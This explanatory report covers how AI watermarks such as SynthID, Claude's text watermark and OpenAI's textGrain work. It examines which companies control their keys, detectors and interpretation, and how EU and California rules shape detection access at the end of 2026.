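# Who should control the watermarking of AI-generated content: one organisation or many?

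## What is there to control in a watermarking system?

An AI watermark is a hidden pattern that a company places in the text, images, audio or video its models produce, so that software can recognise the output later. Unlike the watermark on a banknote, it is meant to go unnoticed by people. The best-known family of AI watermarks is SynthID, from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining SynthID*, dates its first release to August 2023 and reports that over 100 billion images and videos carried the watermark by May 2026. Since 2 August 2026, European Union law has required AI companies serving the EU market to mark what their models generate, and several large developers have adopted watermarks to comply.

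A watermark helps to show whether a particular company's model was used to make or alter a file. Teachers, newsrooms and social networks might all want to check this, but they need software that can look for the right pattern, and in most working systems the pattern is secret. Somebody has to keep the secret, run the software, decide when to change it and tell the public what a result means. One organisation could do all of this, or many could each do a part.

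### How a watermark gets into text

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and then draws one at random. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", where the next word could plausibly be "overcast" or "grey" but not "sugary". An unmarked model uses an arbitrary random number to choose between the plausible words, while a marked model computes that number from a secret key and the last few words. The sentence reads no differently, but anyone who has the key can repeat the computation and check whether the word choices match it.

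Anthropic traces this family of methods to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the version that is easiest to follow. Before each word, the software feeds the key and the preceding word or words into a scrambling function. The result seeds a random number generator, which splits the model's vocabulary into a favoured ("green") half and an unfavoured ("red") half. The software adds a small bonus to the score of every favoured word, and the model draws its next word as usual. The split changes at every step, so "grey" may be favoured in one sentence and unfavoured in the next. When several words are plausible, the bonus makes the model more likely to choose a favoured one. It is too small to displace "Obama" after "Barack", where the model has hardly any choice.

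Detection is a matter of counting. Take a passage of 200 words, and treat each word as one token. A writer who knows nothing of the key will land on favoured words about half the time, so the expected count is 100. Luck moves the count up or down, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½) = √50, or about 7. Suppose the detector finds 130 favoured words. The z-score, which measures how many standard deviations a count lies above its expected value, is

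z = (130 − 100) / √50 ≈ 4.2

and an unmarked passage would score that high about one time in 100,000. In general, for T words of which G are favoured, and a favoured share γ of the vocabulary, z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T).

Testing the same passage with the wrong key produces different lists. The 130 words scatter across both halves, and the count drops back to about 100, for a z-score near zero, because the tester no longer knows which words to count. Without the key, it is hard to establish even that a watermark exists. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) reports an audit of Claude that used only prompts and responses, in which published tests could not settle whether the model carried a watermark.

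Someone also has to choose the score at which a passage counts as marked. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4. A 200-word passage reaches it with 129 favoured words, and about 3 in 100,000 unmarked passages would do so by luck. The example passage passes this threshold but would fail a threshold of 5, which requires 136 favoured words. Raising the threshold from 4 to 5 makes false alarms roughly a hundred times rarer, but the detector also misses more marked passages. In their experiments, the share it caught fell from 76.7% to 50.4% with a weak bonus, and from 98.4% to 97.8% with a stronger one. The right threshold cannot be calculated from mathematics alone, because it depends on whether a false accusation or a missed fake does more harm. A university would probably choose differently from the operator of a spam filter.

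The one-in-100,000 figure also depends on the assumption that each word is an independent draw. If the key happens to favour "Obama" after "Barack", a person who writes the full name thirty times adds thirty favoured words to the count. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting a repeated pair only once.

SynthID-Text, which Google uses for its Gemini models and Anthropic has adapted for Claude, replaces the bonus with a knockout tournament. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. The software draws several candidate tokens, eight in the paper's illustration, according to the model's probabilities. A function seeded by the key and the last four tokens gives each candidate a score of 0 or 1. The software compares the candidates in pairs, keeps the higher-scoring one from each pair, and breaks ties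 at random. It repeats this with a different function each round until one token remains. The detector averages these scores over the whole text and compares the result with a threshold. In the standard form, each token's chance of being chosen, averaged over the random seeds, equals the probability the model gave it. Google tested this form on nearly 20 million live Gemini responses and found no significant difference between users' ratings of marked and unmarked answers.

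All of these methods need plenty of room for choice. Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) illustrates this with eight swappable words, of which seven match the key in the marked version and four in the unmarked one. An unmarked passage would match at least seven about one time in 28, so reliable detection needs more than eight choices. Code and strictly factual prose offer few choices. If Claude only corrects the punctuation in somebody's essay, only those few corrections can carry the mark.

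### Images, audio and video

A finished picture has no next word to choose, so SynthID marks it with a neural network, the encoder, which returns a copy with tiny changes. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google trains the encoder together with a second network, the decoder, which gives any picture a score. Training teaches the decoder to tell marked copies from unmarked pictures even after cropping, rotation or compression, while a limit on visible difference keeps the encoder's changes too small for a viewer to notice. Engineers then run the decoder on known examples and set the score threshold that gives the false positive rate they want.

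The encoder can also write a short message, called the payload, into the picture. The version of SynthID that Google offers to partners fits 136 bits into a 512 by 512 pixel image, and the payload can distinguish customers who share the system. For audio, the mark goes into the sound wave. SynthID treats a video as a series of frames plus a separately marked soundtrack, so, as Rijo notes, Google's checking tool can find a mark in ten seconds of the audio and none in the visuals.

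For images, the trained decoder largely serves the purpose that the key serves for text. A person without access to it cannot run the test, because there is no list of favoured pixels to recompute. *Watermarking for AI Content Detection* (Cao, 2025) describes text, image and audio watermarking with one formal scheme. An encoding function combines content, a message and a secret key; a decoding function uses the same key to recover the message; and a verification function decides whether the message is valid.

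### Other ways to trace content

Srinivasan (2024), in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, compares watermarks with their main alternatives, which are signed metadata, databases of past outputs, and classifiers.

Signed metadata today mostly means Content Credentials, a note attached to a file that records where the file came from and how it was edited. An industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), maintains the open standard. The company that makes the file signs the note with a private cryptographic key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which can't be used to forge one. With an ordinary watermark, the key that detects the mark can also create it, although cryptographers have proposed public-key watermarks that would separate the two abilities. Content Credentials are easy to lose because the note is stored alongside the content,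 so screenshots and many uploads don't preserve it. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that ChatGPT's images carry both kinds of marking because the metadata holds the detail, while a SynthID watermark can remain in the pixels after the metadata is gone.

A company can instead record everything its models produce and check suspect content against that record. The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) lists this method as logging. Dathathri and colleagues object that, for text, it means storing every user's exchanges with the model. Image databases can hold compact fingerprints instead of the pictures, but Gowal and colleagues point out that false matches increase as the database grows, so the company has to delete old entries. They see more promise in combining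 fingerprints with watermarks. If a picture must both contain the right payload and match a stored fingerprint, a new picture with a valid watermark copied onto it fails the second check.

Classifiers estimate from a text's style whether a model wrote it. They look for phrasing that models tend to overuse, such as the word "quietly", which Anthropic admits its models overuse. They need neither a secret nor help from the company behind the model, but they are less reliable. Dathathri and colleagues warn of inconsistent performance and of higher false positive rates for some groups, including non-native speakers. OpenAI withdrew its text classifier in 2023 because of its low accuracy, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society.

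Who has control matters more for watermarks than for classifiers or Content Credentials. Anyone may build a classifier or read Content Credentials, but people can normally detect a watermark only if whoever holds its secret allows them to.

### The five things to hold

A working system gives somebody power over the generator, the watermark and its key, the detector, the update schedule, and the interpretation of results.

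Whoever runs the **generator** decides whether to add a mark. Google can choose to leave nearly uniform images unmarked because they are hard to mark invisibly. Anthropic applies its text watermark at the model level, so customers who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud also receive marked text. It marks text worldwide because it found no durable way to confine the mark to Europe. When anyone can download a model, the person running each copy decides whether to mark its output, and Srinivasan notes that the original developer can no longer see or control that output.

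Whoever holds the **watermark and key** can forge marks as well as find them. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024), which accompanied the open release of Google's scheme, advises developers to keep their settings private because others could otherwise replicate the watermark. With a stolen key, a forger could put an innocent company's mark on offensive text from another model. The designer of the watermark also decides how strongly to influence the model's choices and what the payload records. Anthropic's text watermark identifies no user or organisation, but another designer's could, since 136 bits are more than enough to give every user of a service a separate number.

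Whoever controls the **detector** decides who may use it, how often, and what threshold applies. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the company offers its text detector to eligible bodies such as regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers, and to some businesses, while anyone can check its file credentials for free. Google opened a SynthID portal to the public in October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, reports that the portal bars bulk queries and that Google deletes each upload but keeps a signature of it for 24 hours. Some such limits are for security. An attacker who can submit endless variants of one text may learn which edits remove the mark, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues advise the operator to monitor queries. Monitoring also lets the operator see what a newsroom is checking.

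**Updates** affect the encoder and decoder differently. Gowal and colleagues explain that the decoder can change at any time, but marked pictures already in circulation can't be recalled and keep the version of the mark the encoder gave them. Whoever controls updates must either keep reading old marks, which uses computing power and may preserve old vulnerabilities, or stop reading them, in which case a picture that tested positive last year will test negative. In SynthID-Image, results can also change while both networks stay the same, because the system judges each score against a stored set of marked and unmarked examples, which its operator can change. Srinivasan also raises the question of who keeps a detector running after its developer goes out of business.

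The last thing to control is **interpretation**, because someone has to decide what a detector's output shows about where a text came from. The text detector described in Google's developer documentation has three possible outputs: watermarked, not watermarked and uncertain. A positive result from Anthropic's detector means that Claude probably processed the text, but Claude may have written, translated or heavily edited it. A negative result is compatible with a human author, another company's model, a thorough rewrite or a passage too short to test. OpenAI's public checking tool draws no firm conclusion when it finds no mark.

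The statistics can also be misread. An unmarked passage had a one in 100,000 chance of scoring as high as the example did, but that is not the chance that a flagged passage is unmarked. Suppose a social network tests ten million passages at a threshold of 4, and the detector flags all 1,000 that carry the mark. It will also flag about 300 unmarked passages, so nearly a quarter of the flags are wrong. If the network labels every flagged author a user of AI, the harm comes from its decision to label them, since the detector worked as designed.

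### One holder or several, and what "common" can mean

Different organisations can easily perform these functions. When somebody makes a picture with ChatGPT, OpenAI runs the generator and provides its own checking tool, but the watermarking technique is Google's. With Kirchenbauer and colleagues' method, a third party who has the key can test text without access to the model. Gowal and colleagues describe settings in which the encoder and decoder stay inside one company, are offered to other companies as a service, or become public. The encoder and decoder need not be handled the same way.

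Control of a watermarking system is centralised when one organisation makes the decisions for all or most of the five functions, and decentralised when several organisations divide the decisions and none can make them alone. These are the ends of a range. A system's place on it depends on how that system's decisions are divided, not on how many organisations are in the market. If ten companies each control all five functions for their own models, the market has ten watermarks, each under centralised control.

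The term "common watermark" is also ambiguous, because companies can share any one of a technique, a key, a detector or an authority without having to share the others.

Claude and Gemini both use a form of SynthID-Text, but they do not share a key. Anthropic states that another company's model would have a different one, so running Claude's detector on Gemini's text would repeat the wrong-key test and produce a score near chance.

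Models can also share a key. Hugging Face notes that models that split text into tokens the same way can share watermark settings and a detector. A positive result then points to the group but cannot, on its own, show which model wrote the text. Any member that holds the key could also produce text that passes for another member's.

Google's portal is a common detector. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, reports that it reads SynthID marks in images, audio and video from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow. Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, presents it as a standalone platform for content from Google's AI and its partners' tools. A common detector does not require a common key, because it can hold several and try each in turn, but for text every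 extra key adds another chance of a false alarm. Kirchenbauer and colleagues, who consider giving one model several keys, recommend correcting for the number of tests. Applying the same correction to ten companies' keys, while keeping the overall false positive rate at 3 in 100,000, raises the threshold for each key from 4 to about 4.5, or 132 favoured words in 200. The example passage has 130, so it would no longer count as marked. Image watermarks can avoid much of this problem, since many models can share one mark, with the payload distinguishing between them.

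A common authority can set rules, or certify that products follow them, without holding a key or running a detector. C2PA does this for Content Credentials, and OpenAI has obtained "Conforming Generator Product" status so that platforms can trust the notes on its files. The EU's Code of Practice on marking AI-generated content is a looser example, with about 190 signatories, including Anthropic, which kept its own key.

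## Who controls watermarking at the end of 2026?

Google has the widest control over hidden watermarks in images, video and audio. Several other companies have adopted its SynthID watermark, and Google runs a public detector that checks for their watermarks as well as its own. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each watermark the text their own models write and decide who may test for that watermark.

### A shared detector for images, video and audio

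Google's first partner was the chipmaker Nvidia. Google's 2025 post *SynthID Detector* reports an agreement to mark videos from Nvidia's Cosmos models. OpenAI adopted SynthID for images in May 2026 and for audio in July. InfoQ's *Google Expands SynthID Adoption for AI Watermarking, Previews Content Detection API* (2026) also lists Kakao and the synthetic-voice company ElevenLabs as adopters. By then Google had marked 60,000 years of audio, as well as 100 billion images and videos.

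For more than a year, only selected journalists, media professionals and researchers could use the detector. Kohli announced on 7 October 2026 that Google was opening it to everyone. It detects marks from OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao as well as Google's own, but Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* does not list ElevenLabs among the partners. Evidently, a company can use SynthID without the public being able to check for its mark on the portal.

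The portal accepts 20 file formats but doesn't accept text. According to Rijo, a positive result means that an AI model using SynthID probably made or edited the file. For video and audio, the portal also shows which segments contain the watermark. As with text, a negative result doesn't rule out the use of AI.

Google also sets the conditions of use. Simons found that users must sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account, and a Google representative confirmed that there was no other way to get access. A reporter can check a suspicious photograph, but daily limits and the ban on bulk queries prevent a social network from using the portal to screen everything its users post.

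Google has a separate product for large-scale checks, the Content Detection API, which lets other companies' software submit images automatically. InfoQ reports that Google was previewing it with partners including Shutterstock, Snap and Canva, and that other organisations could apply for early access. Google promotes it as a way to spot content from its own and "other popular models". The API examines noise patterns and other traces in the pixels, so it appears to work at least partly as a classifier, and its results may not mean the same as the portal's.

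The portal's published guidance gives no error rates, but it says that in very rare cases the detector can report a mark in a file that never had one. The nearest figures come from Google's own tests of the version of SynthID it offers to partners. Gowal and colleagues applied 30 common alterations, such as cropping, compression and added noise, to 10,000 photographs. They set the threshold so that the detector would wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked images. With each alteration at its most severe setting, the detector still found 99.72% of marked images, compared with 83.37% for the best competing method.

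Google says people make a million verification requests a day across its tools. If every request involved an unmarked file and the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, it would raise 1,000 false alarms a day. The portal may well use a stricter threshold, but its users cannot choose it.

### Do the companies using SynthID share a key?

The public doesn't know whether the companies using SynthID share a key or each hold their own, but Google's and OpenAI's tools can evidently distinguish the companies' marks. According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, the Gemini app recognises only content from Google's own AI, even though other companies now use SynthID. OpenAI's checking tool recognises only OpenAI's content, while the portal covers all four companies.

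Several arrangements could produce this result. The partners could use the shared service that Gowal and colleagues describe, in which pictures from OpenAI and Kakao would carry the same kind of mark with different payloads. Google could also train a separate encoder and decoder for each partner, or the portal could pass uploads to detectors run by the partners. The paper doesn't identify the arrangement used for OpenAI, Nvidia or Kakao, and neither OpenAI's announcement nor Google DeepMind's product page makes this clear.

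Control over watermarking affects who could forge whose mark. If several companies use the same encoder, a company that can choose the payload could write another's message into a picture. Gowal and colleagues recognise that customers of a shared service may gain access to secrets. Customers can also compare the same picture before and after marking, which makes attacks on the watermark considerably easier. Google could reduce the risk of forgery by running the encoder itself and fixing each customer's payload, but it would then have more control over its partners' marks.

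The public can check OpenAI's media through Google's portal or OpenAI's own tool. OpenAI released its tool for images in May 2026, then extended it to audio in July and let outside organisations build it into their own software. Google forbids automated bulk checks on its portal. OpenAI's tool looks for Content Credentials as well as SynthID, so it can identify a file with a faded watermark if the metadata is intact.

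The two companies also word their results differently. Google's portal reports that a model using SynthID was probably involved, while OpenAI's tool reports whether a file came from OpenAI. When the tool finds nothing, OpenAI tells users that the file could still be OpenAI's, because it may predate the marks, come from an unsupported product, or be an audio clip that is too short.

### Text watermarks and their approved testers

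According to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024), Google began watermarking Gemini's text in 2024 and believed this was the first large-scale use of a text watermark. The technique, SynthID-Text, is open-source, so other companies can use it without sending their text to Google or asking Google to run a detector.

Anthropic did so in August 2026. Simons (2026) reports in *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* that Anthropic's version adds no hidden characters and needs no extra tokens. Anthropic has its own key and, as Every notes, has not published the settings it uses in production. Google supplied the method but has no evident role in running Claude's watermark.

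Anthropic's customers can't simply switch the mark off, but some can make it less reliable. Anthropic has extended marking to models it released before the European law took effect, but warns that six of them, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, may not mark text reliably if a customer changes certain settings. One is temperature, which controls how likely a model is to choose less probable words. A business using one of these models could therefore produce unmarked text without intending to.

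OpenAI developed its own text watermark, textGrain, and gave its customers more choice. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) describes the plan OpenAI announced on 5 October 2026. Over the following weeks, the company would begin watermarking text from ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, for eligible users in the EU. Businesses using its API could turn the watermark on for some models anywhere in the world, but it would be off by default.

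OpenAI and Anthropic responded to the same law with different defaults. For users in Brazil, Anthropic marks Claude's text but OpenAI does not mark ChatGPT's. A Brazilian newspaper with access to both detectors could learn something about Claude's involvement in an article, but it could infer almost nothing about ChatGPT's involvement from a negative result on OpenAI's detector.

Most newspapers can't run either test without approval. *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) points out that most people can't test for Claude's mark. Anthropic's detector is in private preview. Besides the groups already mentioned, Anthropic accepts requests from law enforcement, media and educational organisations, and EU civil society groups. It admits businesses only if they need to check their own Claude output to comply with the law. The company says it plans to widen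 access.

OpenAI accepts applications from researchers and expert organisations and decides each case individually. Its detector reports whether it finds an OpenAI watermark, without revealing the user, the prompt or the conversation. OpenAI kept the tool off the public web because of the risk of missed watermarks and false alarms, and its published test results support that concern. They use a false positive rate of 1%:

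| Passage tested | Share in which the detector found the watermark |
|---|---|
| Psychology, 200 tokens (about 150 words) | About 80% |
| Psychology, 400 tokens (about 300 words) | About 95% |
| After changes to 25% of the words | 17% |

OpenAI also reported substantially lower rates for mathematics, where a writer has less freedom to choose between words.

Editing can damage more of a watermark than the edited words alone, which helps explain the drop after editing. In SynthID-Text, for example, each token's score depends on the four tokens before it, so the detector can recover the original score only if all five are unchanged. If an editor replaces a quarter of the tokens at random, the chance that any particular group of five survives is 0.75⁵, or about 24%. OpenAI may use a different number of preceding words, but any watermark that depends on them has the same weakness.

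The 1% false-positive rate is also high if a flag can lead to an accusation. A university that tested 10,000 essays written without AI would expect to flag about 100. With the threshold of 4 from the earlier worked example, it would flag about 0.3 on average. OpenAI could choose a stricter threshold, but its detector would then miss more marked passages than it did in the tests. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations.

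OpenAI says textGrain performed at least as well as the alternatives it tested, including SynthID for text. Rijo found no figures for that comparison in the published documents. OpenAI plans to release textGrain as open-source software, which would let outsiders test the method with their own keys. They would still need OpenAI's key, or access to its detector, to find the watermark in ChatGPT's text.

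### Meta's open tools and downloadable models

Meta has released software that both adds and detects watermarks. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (Fernandez, 2025), a doctoral thesis written at Meta and the French research institute Inria, describes some of the research behind these releases. One method marks speech so that a detector can pick out the artificial sections of a recording. Another alters an image generator so that all its pictures carry a watermark without a separate marking step.

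Gowal and colleagues list Meta's open watermarking models for images, audio and video. Among them, Watermark Anything can mark separate areas of one picture but carries only 32 bits, while the newer version of Video Seal carries 256. Microsoft has also released an image watermark, InvisMark. Anyone can download these tools and run a detector without the developer's permission.

An open detector doesn't necessarily make every mark readable, however. Some image systems put the same secret message into every marked picture. The detector extracts a message from a suspect picture and reports a watermark if enough of its bits match those of the secret message. Someone who has the software but doesn't know the secret message can't run this test. If a company used Video Seal in this way, the message would serve as its key, and the company would still decide who could check its pictures.

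If the message is public, anyone can check a picture for it, but anyone can also use the same software to write it into a picture. Open access also makes marks easier to remove, because an attacker can study the detector and adjust a picture until the detector no longer finds the mark. Gowal and colleagues consider such removal particularly easy against open models, but suggest that choosing the message carefully can still limit forgery.

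Meta's releases don't include a public service for checking whether content came from Meta's own AI. Gowal and colleagues knew of no such service in October 2025, although Meta had announced plans to show users of Facebook, Instagram and Threads the information in Content Credentials. Google's portal doesn't list Meta among the companies it covers.

There is no single watermarking practice for models with downloadable weights. For text, developers can use SynthID-Text through Transformers, a widely used software library from Hugging Face. The library adds the watermark only if they supply a configuration for it when generating text, so marking is optional. According to i-SCOOP, a technology website, each watermark needs a detector trained to recognise it. Others can therefore check for a developer's watermark only if the developer also provides a detector.

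Stability AI has used open watermarking software with its image models, but Gowal and colleagues say its use is hard to track. Imatag has released an image model that uses the built-in method from Fernandez's research, so images are marked by default when anyone runs the model unchanged. A sufficiently skilled user can try to train the mark out of the downloaded weights, and the developer can't stop them.

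### Where control is concentrated

When Fernandez completed the thesis in January 2025, normally only a model's owner could test for its watermark. Google's portal can now test media from OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. OpenAI also lets the public check its own images and audio, and approved outsiders can use OpenAI's and Anthropic's text detectors. In all these services, though, outsiders receive an answer from the operator's detector and don't hold the key.

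The table sets out who makes each decision. Where the companies have not disclosed an arrangement, it is marked as not public.

| System | Generator | Key | Detector | Updates | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID in Google's images, video and audio | Google | Google | Google, with public access | Google | Google |
| SynthID in partners' media | Each partner | Not public | Google's portal; OpenAI also has its own tool | Not public | Google for the portal, OpenAI for its tool |
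| SynthID-Text in Gemini | Google | Google | Google; the public portal excludes text | Google | Google |
| Claude's text watermark | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, with access by approval | Anthropic | Anthropic explains results; approved testers apply them |
| textGrain | OpenAI for ChatGPT and Codex; customers decide for the API | OpenAI | OpenAI, with access by approval | OpenAI | OpenAI explains results; approved testers apply them |
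| Meta's open tools | Whoever uses them | Whoever sets the secret message, if there is one | Anyone with the software and the message | Meta releases versions; users choose when to install them | Whoever runs the test |
| SynthID-Text in downloadable models | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model, or someone they trust with the configuration | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the test |

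Control over watermarking is most concentrated for Google's own media and the three companies' text watermarks. In both cases, the company that makes the model also holds the key and runs the detector, and it can change either at any time. Approved testers can reach their own conclusions about a passage, but the company can withdraw their approval.

SynthID's use by other companies divides control further. OpenAI decides which of its products add the mark and can report on its own files, while Google provides the technique and a second detector. A user can therefore check a file in two places, but a fault could affect both detectors if they run the same underlying software. It is also unclear whether OpenAI could still read its old marks if the partnership ended.

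Meta's tools and the open version of SynthID-Text spread control most widely because no company can withdraw every copy. But with these tools, someone who has a suspicious file must work out which tool and which secret message or key to try. Google's portal covers pictures from four companies in one visit. To check a paragraph of text, that person would need separate approval from Anthropic and OpenAI, and could not use the portal to find out whether Gemini wrote it.

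## Do European and Californian rules call for one detector or many?

Both sets of rules call for many detectors. European Union law and California's AI Transparency Act each require a provider to mark what its AI produces and offer a way to check for the mark, but the tool only has to recognise that provider's output. In Europe, companies that have signed a voluntary code must also connect their detectors by 2 February 2027. California has no such deadline, but from 1 January 2027 it will require large online platforms to look for standard provenance data in what people post.

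### What Article 50(2) requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", allowing for the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The later deadline may be why OpenAI could wait until October to announce its text watermark.

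The article doesn't define the four requirements. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted, gives each a working meaning:

- Effective: people can get a result and understand it.
- Reliable: the detector accurately separates the provider's output from other content, across different lengths and subjects.
- Robust: detection survives ordinary handling, such as compression, screenshots or translation into another language and back, and providers have tested it against deliberate attacks.
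- Interoperable: people can detect AI content whichever marking technique its provider uses.

The Code sets no maximum error rate, so each provider chooses its own threshold. Until recognised benchmarks exist, signatories test their systems against internal ones, and regulators can review the results.

### Why the Code names no single technique

Signatories must normally apply at least digitally signed metadata and a hidden watermark to images, audio, video, and text inside files such as PDFs. Plain text can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough, and passages shorter than 200 tokens are exempt. OpenAI's tests showed that detection is still weak at 200 tokens.

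A company can choose any watermark that meets the requirements, including one from another supplier, but it remains legally responsible for the result. It can also use a single technique if it proves to regulators that this works at least as well as the combination. The drafters left the choice open partly to allow for new methods and partly because they judged that in most cases no existing technique could meet all four requirements alone.

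The European Commission's study of text marking, by Giovanni Puccetti of Italy's National Research Council, explains that a mark that survives editing also survives malicious editing. Inserting "not" into a passage marked with SynthID-Text changes the scores of only about five tokens. A 200-word statement would probably still test positive with its meaning reversed, and the provider would appear responsible for it. Signed metadata exposes such tampering, but adding it to the watermark doesn't fully solve the problem, because a forger can easily delete the metadata and then edit the text.

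### What each company's detector must offer

Signatories can run an online detection service, release downloadable detection software, or publish a specification from which anyone can build a detector. Outsiders can run the test themselves if they have the software or specification, but the provider of an online service receives every request and can refuse it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic use online services.

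The general public must be able to use a system's detector if they may encounter its output. Watermarks in plain text are an exception, because weak results could mislead people. A provider may limit the detector for these watermarks to verified experts with a legitimate need, including regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups. Anthropic's and OpenAI's approval schemes appear to rely on this exception. The exception is supposed to last only until better text detectors become the state of the art, but the Code gives no end date.

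Detection must be free, except that a provider with fewer than one million monthly users may charge heavy users a reasonable fee if its detector is expensive to run. No signatory may charge regulators, the media, fact-checkers, researchers, schools or civil society groups, or limit how many requests they make. Google's public portal has daily limits, so Google would have to give a fact-checking organisation another route, perhaps through the Content Detection API. The Commission's Code also encourages rate limits as a defence against attackers, so a provider has to establish who is asking before it can lift them.

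The provider must delete a submitted file straight after the test, although it may briefly keep minimal data, such as traffic logs, for security. Where technically feasible, the provider must also say in its result whether the evidence came from metadata, a watermark or something else. On request, the user can download a signed record containing a timestamp and a hash, which is a short code calculated from the file. A newspaper could later use this record to show which file it had checked and when.

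The Code also restricts how companies replace or withdraw detectors. A company may replace a detector only if the new one works at least as well and can read old marks. If OpenAI stopped using SynthID, for example, it would still have to detect the pictures it had already marked, and would presumably need Google's cooperation. A company that developed its own detector and stops offering any, perhaps because it is closing, must make the detector available to market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that enforce product rules. These authorities could then check old content, but the Code doesn't require them to offer the service to the public.

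### How separate detectors could work together

Puccetti's study assessed five families of text-marking and detection methods, including watermarks, metadata and logging. It found that all five could meet its accessibility requirement, which was that people could easily run a check and interpret the answer. None could provide a single detection method across companies and techniques unless providers agreed with one another and with regulators.

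Puccetti proposes a "Centralized Verifier" as one solution. A trusted authority would run a public website where anyone could submit text. The website would check for signed metadata and, if it found none, send the text to each participating provider's detector. Providers would join voluntarily. In a "Decentralized Verifier", several trusted third parties would offer similar services, and providers would have fewer common standards to follow.

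Even in the centralised version, the providers would keep the keys and detectors, while the authority would control who could submit text and how the results appeared. This arrangement has a privacy drawback, since a journalist checking a leaked document would be sending it to the authority and possibly to every participating AI company.

The Code's drafters also considered a common service. In the first draft, the European Commission's *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025), they asked for technical advice on creating "shared aggregated verifier(s)". The final Code makes a shared verifier optional and lets signatories choose how to connect their detectors.

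They can adopt a common public interface that lets any checking tool send a file to several companies' detectors and interpret the results. Each company keeps its own detector, but the chance of a false alarm rises with the number of detectors consulted. If a tool consults 20 independent detectors, each with a false positive rate of 1%, the chance that at least one flags an unmarked passage is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

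A company can instead add a signpost, an openly readable mark that identifies the right detector. The checking tool then needs to run only that detector, which avoids most of the extra false alarms. But if the method for reading the signpost is public, an attacker may be able to work out how to erase or replace it. A false signpost could send a marked picture to the wrong company, whose detector would find nothing, although it would not forge the secret watermark. Under the Code, a signpost must have safeguards against misuse and must not make the other watermarks less robust.

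The option closest to a single detector is a shared service run by a consortium of signatories. Any other signatory, including small companies, must be able to join, and the service must work with detectors outside the consortium. Google's portal resembles this arrangement because it checks for marks from four companies. To qualify as a consortium's detector, it would apparently have to accept signatories that use watermarks other than SynthID.

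Signatories may also propose another solution that works about as well. One company could therefore use signposts while another used a common interface, and a checking tool would have to support both. According to the Code, established interoperability standards exist only for signed metadata. Signatories have promised to help develop other standards and to adopt them as they emerge.

### Who has signed

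The European Commission (2026) counted 266 signatories to the new Code on 18 November, of which 103 had signed the rules for providers. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta had refused to sign the EU's separate code for general-purpose AI in 2025, arguing that it restricted innovation (Euronews, 2025). OpenAI supported the new Code but asked, in *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026), for enough flexibility to reflect the limits of current techniques.

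Amazon, IBM and Elon Musk's xAI are not on the list. The European Commission lists Amazon and IBM as signatories of the 2025 code, and says xAI accepted only its chapter on safety and security. Massin (2026), who heads Google's government affairs work with the EU institutions, names five Google watermarking partners, of which only OpenAI is on the list.

A company that hasn't signed the Code must still obey Article 50(2) if its systems fall within the law. According to the European Commission, it must show that its own measures are adequate, and regulators will assess them individually. But the February deadline comes from the Code, so non-signatories have no fixed date for connecting their detectors.

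### California's rules

California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024 as SB 942. Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025) reports that a second law, AB 853, postponed the Act's start from 1 January to 2 August 2026 and added duties for large platforms. The legislature then rewrote many of the rules for AI providers in SB 1000, which took effect on 30 September 2026.

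According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the Act previously applied to generative AI systems with more than one million monthly users, but now covers any such system that is publicly accessible in California, with exemptions for some video games and, until 2029, for assistive technology. The marking and detection duties apply to images, video and audio. In a statement in the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), the people who led the drafting of the EU's provider rules described the two regimes as aligned. However, only the EU requires providers to mark text.

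Each provider must embed a hidden disclosure that gives its name, the system and version, the time and date, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. As far as is technically feasible, the disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, and must work with recognised industry standards. TechInformed notes that the original Act didn't name C2PA. Ordinary metadata would probably not meet the permanence requirement. A watermark has less room for details, but the law allows the disclosure to link to a permanent website containing them.

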